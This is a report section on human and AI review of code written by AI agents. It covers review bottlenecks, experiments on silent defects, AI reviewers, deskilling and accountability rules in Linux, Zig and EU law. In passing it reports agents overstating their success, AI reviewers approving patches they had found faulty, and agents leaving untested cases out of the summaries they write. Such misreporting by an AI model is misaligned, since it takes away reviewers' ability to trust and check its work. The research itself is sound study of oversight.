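LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

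In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. This is perhaps the most worrying figure, because these teams can't direct their limited time to the riskiest changes.

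CodeRabbit benefits if managers believe that people can't keep up, but other data also suggest that they can't. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. It also cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The amount of code added rose by 281% in the first month, but the increase faded after two months, so some of the pressure on reviewers may be temporary.

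### What reviewers say they require

In a survey published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Initially, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. The table gives some of the paired answers.

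| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at first | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| If a doubt remains, approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If a doubt remains, block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

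Respondents use tests more on AI-written code but are less willing to approve it based on tests alone. Their reluctance makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, as it did for the refund change. Reasoning through the critical cases could have exposed the defect in that change if the reviewer had thought of a second refund.

In the last two rows, the reviewer had doubts about a part of the change that was probably fine but that they couldn't verify in time. Blocking the change in that situation is a strict rule, and a team that applied it to every large AI-written change would soon have a long queue.

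Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve and explained why, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten business rules. About 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

### What reviewers do

The survey covers self-reported habits, which GitHub records match only partly. *3100 Opinions* reports that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had run the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

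*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises other studies of GitHub that are just as hard to interpret. In one, people who commented on agents' pull requests were often steering the agent rather than judging its code. In another, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code, which could mean they were more careful or that the code needed more corrections.

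None of these records show how often reviewers catch a defect that the tests miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Looks Fine to Me* by having 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

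Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Success depended heavily on the task. For each defect, the researchers identified an input that would reveal it.

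| Task | Silent defect | Input that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund, which should leave zero | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" when sorting | Two tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request placed later in the list | 5 of 11 |
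| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | Two readings for one machine, out of order | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that only touch | One class that ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |

Each of these inputs contains two related records, just as the shop's defect appears only with two refunds on one order. Trying the same action twice is therefore an easy habit for a reviewer to adopt, though six defects chosen by researchers may not be typical.

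Few participants skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the provided checks, but often this was only rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they looked into a risk specific to the task, and in 35 this produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects without such a test.)

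All the participants knew that an agent had written the code, but knowing this was not enough to make them catch its errors. This fits the mixed results of experiments with authorship labels. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with coding agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, though part of that time must have gone into fixing it.

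A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task the agent completed correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles how people stop reading permission prompts when most are harmless.

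Professional reviewers might do better on code they have to maintain. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. On the other hand, each task involved a single function with a written list of requirements, while reviewers at work often have a much larger change and a vaguer request.

### Inspecting evidence instead of all the code

Aleti and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect people to read everything agents write. They propose that reviewers examine the evidence for relying on a change, and read the code only selectively. The evidence should show whether the change meets its requirements and whether the main decisions have good reasons behind them. It should also state the agent's assumptions, its uncertainty and how the change might fail. For the refund change, a summary might look like this:

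| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Add partial refunds" | Manager |
| Rule in the code | A refund may not exceed the price of the order | Agent |
| Origin of the rule | The agent's own assumption; it opened no refund policy | Session record |
| Tests | One passed: a refund of 60 on an order of 100 | Test runner |
| Untested cases | A second refund on the same order | Agent |
| Cost of a mistake | The shop pays out too much and may not recover the money | Agent |

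A reviewer could read this in a minute, and the entry about a second refund would probably lead them to the defect. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this idea some support, because participants usually recognised a defect once they had evidence of it, though producing that evidence was harder. But they had chosen the tests themselves, so they already suspected something. People who receive the same result in a summary may pay less attention to it.

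One objection is that the agent selects what goes into the summary. Aleti and colleagues write that trustworthiness would depend partly on what the system "chooses to reveal". The most useful entry in the example is the untested case of a second refund, which a real agent would probably have left out. The agent's check was faulty because it missed that case, so the agent had no reason to list it. Yang and colleagues found that agents also tend to overstate their success in their reports. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

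A team can reduce this problem by taking the choice away from the agent. The team can set the list of items in advance and have software fill in as many as possible from the session record and the test runner. It can also add standard questions, such as what happens if somebody performs the same action twice. Finally, it can read a random sample of changes in full. If the team reads one change in ten, and 20 changes have summaries that hide a fault, it has an 88% chance of reading at least one of those 20, though the reader still has to spot the fault.

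Aleti and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. A fair test would give some reviewers the full code and others a summary with selected code, and count how many silent defects each group catches in the same time.

### AI reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further and argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at least as well as people. Agents can pass on knowledge, for example, by writing explanations and updating documentation whenever a change is merged. But these only help people who read them, and an agent can't take ownership of the refund code the way a colleague can. The claim that agents find defects at least as well as people is easier to test.

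In November 2026, Shen and colleagues published a test of three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 failed a stricter standard based mainly on stronger tests. The models could read the project and run code, and each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering.

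The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted fewer of them at high effort (45%) than at low effort (67%). The models rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct patches.

Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 would approve about eight of those 17 and reject about five of the 83 correct ones, raising the share of correct patches among those merged from 83% to 91%. That gain is worthwhile at about ten cents per review, but about 9% of merged patches would still be wrong, which is too many to stop checking.

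The true error rates may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter tests check, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three models tested, made this judgment, and no person confirmed it. The lead author's organisation makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, although these results do not favour such tools.

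The reviewers sometimes found the problem and approved the patch anyway. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss these warnings, so somebody should also read the comments on approved changes.

Many teams seem to check the wrong part of an AI reviewer's output. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That check removes false alarms, which were the rarer error in the study by Shen and colleagues, but it doesn't catch faulty changes that the tool passes. False alarms can still be a problem elsewhere, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make models more likely to criticise correct code.

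### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A model that reviews its own code in a new session doesn't have the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it is likely to be less biased towards its earlier decisions. But it still has the same training, and if that training led it to treat each refund separately when writing the check, it may well do so again when reviewing it.

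Different models can share errors too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made even more similar errors.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment also doesn't show how well a model detects its own mistakes.

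In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned it either unchanged or corrected. The table shows how many of the final solutions were correct.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
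|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own solutions considerably, so a model's review of its own code can be useful. Review by a different model isn't always better. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13, while Claude's reviews of its own solutions fixed three and broke three. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence, at least on self-contained problems with complete instructions. Letting the reviewer comment without changing the code would have prevented the damage, but someone would then have to decide which comments to accept.

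An AI reviewer, like an AI tester, lacks the shop's refund rule unless somebody supplies it. A human reviewer who has worked at the shop may already know it, which is probably the best reason to keep people in the process. That reason applies mainly to reviewers who know the business, but in the LeadDev survey only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

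### Review after release

Aleti and colleagues also want review to continue after code is deployed. They would treat the code as provisional and have AI agents monitor it for signs of a problem, such as unusual resource use, security warnings and departures from expected behaviour. If they find one, the team can withdraw the change.

Monitoring has a great advantage over tests because customers do things no engineer thought of. The shop's tests never included a second refund, but a customer eventually asked for one. Ordinary monitoring still wouldn't have caught the overpayment, because the program didn't crash or slow down, and each payment was within the limit in the code. The shop needs a monitor that compares the total refunded on each order with what the customer paid, which would raise an alarm at the first overpayment, with a loss of 20. The best source for such a rule is the shop's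 accounts, because they don't depend on how the agent understood the request.

A gradual release can limit the damage from a defect, but it also delays the defect's discovery. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders a week and one in 2,000 leads to an overpayment of 20. If the new code handles every order, the shop loses about 100 a week and has its first case within days. If the code handles only 5% of orders, the shop loses about 5 a week, but the first case takes four weeks to appear on average. A team that extends the release to all orders after two weeks without an overpayment would probably still have the defect.

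Some harm also can't be reversed. The shop can correct a refund rule and absorb a small loss, but it can't make customers' addresses private again once an outside contractor has read them in a log. Changes that handle personal data therefore need more checking before release, however good the monitoring is.

Few teams seem ready to rely on monitoring. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no measures of code review. Without such figures, a team can't tell whether its reviewers or its monitors are missing more defects. People also don't learn how code works by monitoring it, but whoever responds to an alarm about refunds has to understand the refund code well enough to fix it.

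## Whether engineers keep the skill to oversee

Every check that relies on a person needs someone skilled enough to do it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. Today's advanced programmers mostly learned by writing code themselves, but agents now write much of the code.

### Bainbridge's argument

This worry is much older than coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its human operators more important and also worse at their job. The argument has five steps:

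1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary operation, because by then something has usually gone wrong.
3. People acquire such skill only through practice with feedback, and lose it if they don't use it.
4. Watching a system that nearly always works is not practice of this kind.
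5. So automation takes away the practice that people need for its rare failures.

The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The first step describes software fairly well. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Of those surveyed, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards directing and checking AI output. But the hard cases are not rare yet. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they got. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms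 all day get plenty of practice, so the problem should grow as agents improve and engineers step in less often.

Taking over a failed program also requires more skill than average, since tests and reviews tend to remove the easy errors first. But engineers usually have more time than plant operators. Bainbridge describes operators who arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking control. Code doesn't change while an engineer reads it, and a team can often restore the previous version before looking for the fault.

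The best evidence that experts lose unused skills comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI, according to a study cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Comparable measurements of experienced programmers are hard to find. Most software experiments test whether people learn something new rather than whether they forget what they knew.

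Reviewing code gives more practice than watching dials because it requires reasoning about what the program does. But it may not give enough to maintain the skill, and a hurried reviewer can approve a change without reasoning about it, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing what they were.

The concern about later generations may be the most serious one for software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites payroll data in which employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. The decline began around the release of ChatGPT, but that timing doesn't prove that AI caused it. Whatever the cause, employing fewer junior engineers now will leave the field with fewer experienced engineers later.

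### Three different losses

People who worry about "deskilling" often mean different things, and a team can suffer one loss without the others.

| Loss | In the refund example | How a team recovers |
|---|---|---|
| General programming skill | Nobody can see that the check lets a customer claim twice | Months or years of practice |
| Understanding of a codebase | Nobody knows which other parts of the program use the refund total | Reading and changing the code |
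| Memory of why a design was chosen | Nobody knows why the limit leaves out postage | Often impossible unless somebody wrote it down |

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and the lack of recorded goals and reasons "intent debt". In a course Storey taught, student teams built software products, and by week eight one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Student projects had such problems before AI tools too, so one team's experience can't show how much of this was due to AI.

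Practitioners give similar accounts in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). One said, "accepting AI-generated code is effortless. Understanding it takes work." They say that developers don't gain the understanding they would have built up by writing the code themselves, and that review spreads less knowledge as the volume of code grows. Deadlines make this worse.

The Computing Community Consortium's workshop report gives expert opinion on all three losses but no measurements of its own. Burns and colleagues expect AI to widen the differences between developers, with highly skilled engineers becoming much more productive while weaker ones don't fully understand the generated code, come to depend on the tool and eventually lose skill. Their warning that the reasons behind a generated system's design are "entirely lost" is too strong, because a team can keep its instructions and session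 records, though these contain only the reasons somebody stated.

### An experiment on learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment on programming skill. The 52 participants programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. All had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

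Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

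The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is worrying because overseeing an agent depends on that skill. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI making more mistakes and having to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

Scores also differed greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
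|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

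People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. But these groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The random assignment supports the overall gap between the AI and no-AI groups, but not the differences in this table.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the participants didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. An engineer who needs the library every week might catch up. But agents leave people even less to do than a chat assistant does, so the loss could be larger with current tools.

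### Later experiments and long-term data

Later studies mostly found a loss too. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and colleagues had 55 computer science students write short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% vs. 69%) but remembered less about them, both immediately afterwards (41% vs. 53%) and two days later (39% vs. 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less in the first place.

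In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied whether people understand their own code. They asked 54 students to build a small web game. Some had a coding agent, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then added features with only the chatbot, and they did about equally well. The agent's better code seems to have made up for its users' weaker understanding, since among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at adding features.

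In Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 students, academics and developers looked for errors that the researchers had planted in their programs. On average, they found 11% more errors and worked 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with an LLM. People who relied heavily on AI and engaged little with the task showed a significant loss of understanding.

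Some studies found no loss. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person study that found no major difference in understanding, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Bergh and colleagues cite an early study of beginners in which AI improved coding performance without significantly affecting what they retained, even a week later. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable evidence that developers are slower or faster at changing AI-assisted code by hand. So AI-assisted code may be no harder to maintain, even if the people who generated it understand it less well.

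Using AI can also improve people's skills. According to Yao, chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, and call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they started using it. However, a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still does the thinking. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026), AI-generated traces of how programs run helped beginners at one university but made no overall difference at another.

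Yao has the longest record of programming skill, covering 10,419 users of the contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users whose habits fitted AI use one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI showed no significant loss. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice. But the timing of the change in habits didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so some of the change may be unrelated to AI.

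Workplace data provide less evidence about skill. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova et al., 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more. The logs don't show whether these developers could have managed without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap, because experiments can measure what people do without the tool but only on a small scale, while usage data cover many people but don't measure what they learn. The experiments show fairly clearly that handing over a task reduces what people learn from it, but it is still unknown whether years of this make professional engineers worse at oversight.

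### The comparison with compilers

If English becomes the new programming language, perhaps engineers can stop reading source code, since programmers have given up a similar skill before. Early programmers wrote machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. Compilers took over that work, and software development survived even though few engineers today can read machine code.

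The history does show that losing a skill is harmless when the job no longer needs it. Engineers could stop reading machine code because compilers are precisely specified and predictable. The programming language's definition determines what each valid line means, so if the shop's source code contains the rule *R* + *r* ≤ *P*, a correct compiler must produce a program that applies it. If the shop still pays out too much, the engineer can nearly always find the mistake in the source. Compiling the same source again produces a program that behaves the same way.

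An English instruction has neither advantage. Burns and colleagues point out that natural language is ambiguous and has no formal semantics, meaning no exact rules for what a sentence requires a program to do. They also note that agents' outputs vary from run to run. "Add partial refunds" fits both the faulty check and the correct one. The lack of a specification is the more serious problem, because an agent that wrote the faulty check every time would be predictable, but the shop would still lose money.

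A team can also delete its machine code and rebuild it from the source, but the shop couldn't delete its refund code, give an agent the same three words and expect the same program back. The source code is still the only complete description of what the program does, so someone has to be able to read it.

Compilers also have bugs, and the C language leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined. But an engineer can work for years without encountering a compiler bug, while agents' mistakes are much more common.

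The comparison works much better when an engineer writes a formal specification and a machine proves that the code meets it. People can then leave much of the code unread, but they need enough skill to notice that *r* ≤ *P* is the wrong rule. Burns and colleagues want education to move from coding towards requirements, specifications and system design, which would suit this way of working. They also concede that students will no longer build mental models through programming and that teachers will need entirely new methods. Nobody has yet shown that people can learn to judge programs well without writing many of them.

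### What might preserve skill and understanding

Attempting a task before asking for help is a sensible habit, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though this may be because people who were struggling asked more often. Shen and Tamkin's finding about errors also supports trying first, since people who do so run into more errors.

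The evidence on asking for explanations is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for them tended to score high, but in the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six people who asked the agent to explain the codebase understood their code no better than the rest. The nine who referred to specific code elements in their requests did better, averaging 74% on the comprehension questions. People who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically, but they had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand. They still scored below the chatbot group's average, so careful review may not fully replace writing code.

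Better evidence supports tools that give hints instead of answers. Yao describes a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on later exams taken without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. An engineer learning a new library could likewise ask an agent for hints, though that would be slower than letting it write the code.

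None of these habits preserves the reasons for a design. For that, Storey recommends decision records, short notes of what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. The shop's note might read, "The refund limit leaves out postage because the carrier doesn't pay us back. We considered including it for damaged goods." A team should write the note when it makes the decision, because the reasons may be impossible to reconstruct later. Storey also suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and warns that AI-generated documentation can make a team appear to understand its software when it doesn't. These proposals are plausible but largely untested. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

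Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Software teams can easily do either, by reserving some ordinary changes for people to write, or by restoring an old version of the code with a known bug and asking an engineer to find the bug without an agent. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so such exercises should teach general strategies, such as trying the same action twice. The exercises would also show whether anyone on the team can still find a fault like the refund defect unaided.

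## Accountability for AI-written code

Accountability for a change means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain it, repair it when it fails, and bear the consequences. An engineer may have the skill to find a fault but no duty to deal with it. An agent can help with explanations and repairs, but it can't pay a customer back, lose its job or appear in court, so people or organisations must be accountable.

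Accountability differs from both authorship and legal liability. A team that buys a program from a contractor is accountable for it even though the team wrote none of the code. Legal liability exists only where the law requires somebody to pay compensation or a fine. The engineer who submitted the shop's refund change may have to explain and fix it without owing anyone money. If the program charged customers twice, the shop would owe them a refund even if no engineer had been careless.

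### One change and three people

Suppose Ana gives the manager's request to an agent and submits the result, and Ben approves it without reading it. Both then move to other teams. A year later Carla, who now maintains the payment code, gets the complaint about the missing 20.

| Duty | Ana, who prompted the agent | Ben, who approved the change | Carla, who maintains the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Knows the request, but perhaps not why the agent chose its rule | Can explain only why nobody read the code | Has to work it out from the code |
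| Repair | Has left the team | Has left the team | Does it |
| Bear the consequences | Few, unless someone traces the change | Few, unless someone traces the change | Loses days of work and handles the complaints |

Carla carries most of the burden and had no say in the change. Ana should answer for submitting code she didn't understand, and Ben for approving it, because colleagues take an approval to mean that someone has looked at the code. The shop should answer for the loss and for giving Carla code that no one could explain. A provenance record would identify Ana and Ben, but too late to make either of them read the code. It would help more to require that, before the merge, whoever will maintain the change agrees to do so.

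Reviewers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would own it after the merge. They call missing reasons, tests and ownership "reviewability debt", since the reviewer has to make up for them. If the reviewer doesn't, as Ben didn't, that work falls to the maintainer.

Many developers accept that using AI doesn't reduce their responsibility. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, drew up 35 guidelines for using AI from the accounts of 860 Microsoft developers, then tested them a year later on 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer. The second group described delegating work they could verify and keeping judgment and accountability for themselves. They wanted to adopt the guidelines in 89% of their ratings, though Choudhuri and colleagues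 warn that people may endorse guidelines they wouldn't follow.

### The Linux kernel's signature

This problem is harder for open-source projects because they take code from strangers who can later disappear. The Linux kernel relies on a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors add to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

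The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Maintainers may also demand extra tests, review the change after others, or ask for an explanation to check that the contributor understands the code.

These rules would handle the refund case fairly well. They would have required Ana to understand the check before submitting it. Ben's name would be on record too, because kernel maintainers add their own sign-off when they pass a change along. Carla's role would have been settled in advance, since the kernel has a script that lists the maintainers of any part of the code. But a sign-off only identifies who must answer for the code, and Ana could still have signed without reading it.

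The Linux kernel project has meanwhile stopped requiring contributors to label AI-assisted changes. Under the documentation for Linux 7.0, contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. By September 2026, the tag only had to contain the word "LLM", plus any special analysis tools, and by November the requirement was gone. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the reason was that only about 10% of 18,533 changes to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. As one developer had pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list in July, people can deny having used AI, and nobody can prove otherwise.

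The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are still useful when some people ignore them. That is true of most rules, but a tagging rule could also mislead maintainers into assuming that a person wrote any untagged code, when a missing tag would usually be no evidence of that. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

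Maintainers still want to know how a change was made, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but they now expect to find this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the permanent changelog. LPAR, a personal blog, complains that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-written code caused a defect. The complaint is partly fair, but a tag on a tenth of all changes couldn't have answered that question either.

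### Zig's ban

The *Code of Conduct* of Zig, an open-source programming language, bans AI-generated code and prose, as well as the use of language models to fix grammar, translate, brainstorm or find bugs. Contributors may write in their native language instead of having a model translate.

The main argument for the ban concerns a contributor's future value to the project and has little to do with whether the code is correct. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), which draws on experience at the foundation that runs the project, compares a review to a bet on the contributor, since most of the value comes later, once that person has become trusted and productive. Suppose helping a newcomer through a first change takes a maintainer three hours more than writing it alone, and a newcomer who stays eventually saves the project 20 hours. If one newcomer in four stays, the project saves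 an average of five hours per newcomer, which is more than the three hours spent. If only one in ten stays, because the rest are passing a model's answers along, the average saving falls to two hours and the project loses time.

Some data support the premise that regular contributors matter most. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors but made under 2% of the changes. The premise that people who use AI won't stay or learn is weaker, because some will, and Zig's ban turns them away too. The ban also excludes reports of real bugs found by language models. Zig can't prove AI use any better than the kernel can, though a clear ban makes it easier to act against people who admit it.

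In 2025 QEMU, which makes software for emulating computers, decided to decline AI-generated code. The licensing of such code was unsettled, so contributors couldn't credibly sign a statement that they had the right to submit it. A patch from May 2026 would relax the ban. The kernel's developers accept the same legal uncertainty and leave the person who signs to deal with it.

Outright bans on AI are uncommon. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, of which only 118 had a policy on AI. Among those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

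### What EU law requires

Legislatures can impose fines and require compensation, which goes further than a project's power to refuse a contribution. The three most relevant laws are EU laws, and they place their duties mainly on companies.

| Law | Who has the main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 August 2026 for most such systems in the original text; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
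| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of connected products, including software | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and others | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,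 training and authority.

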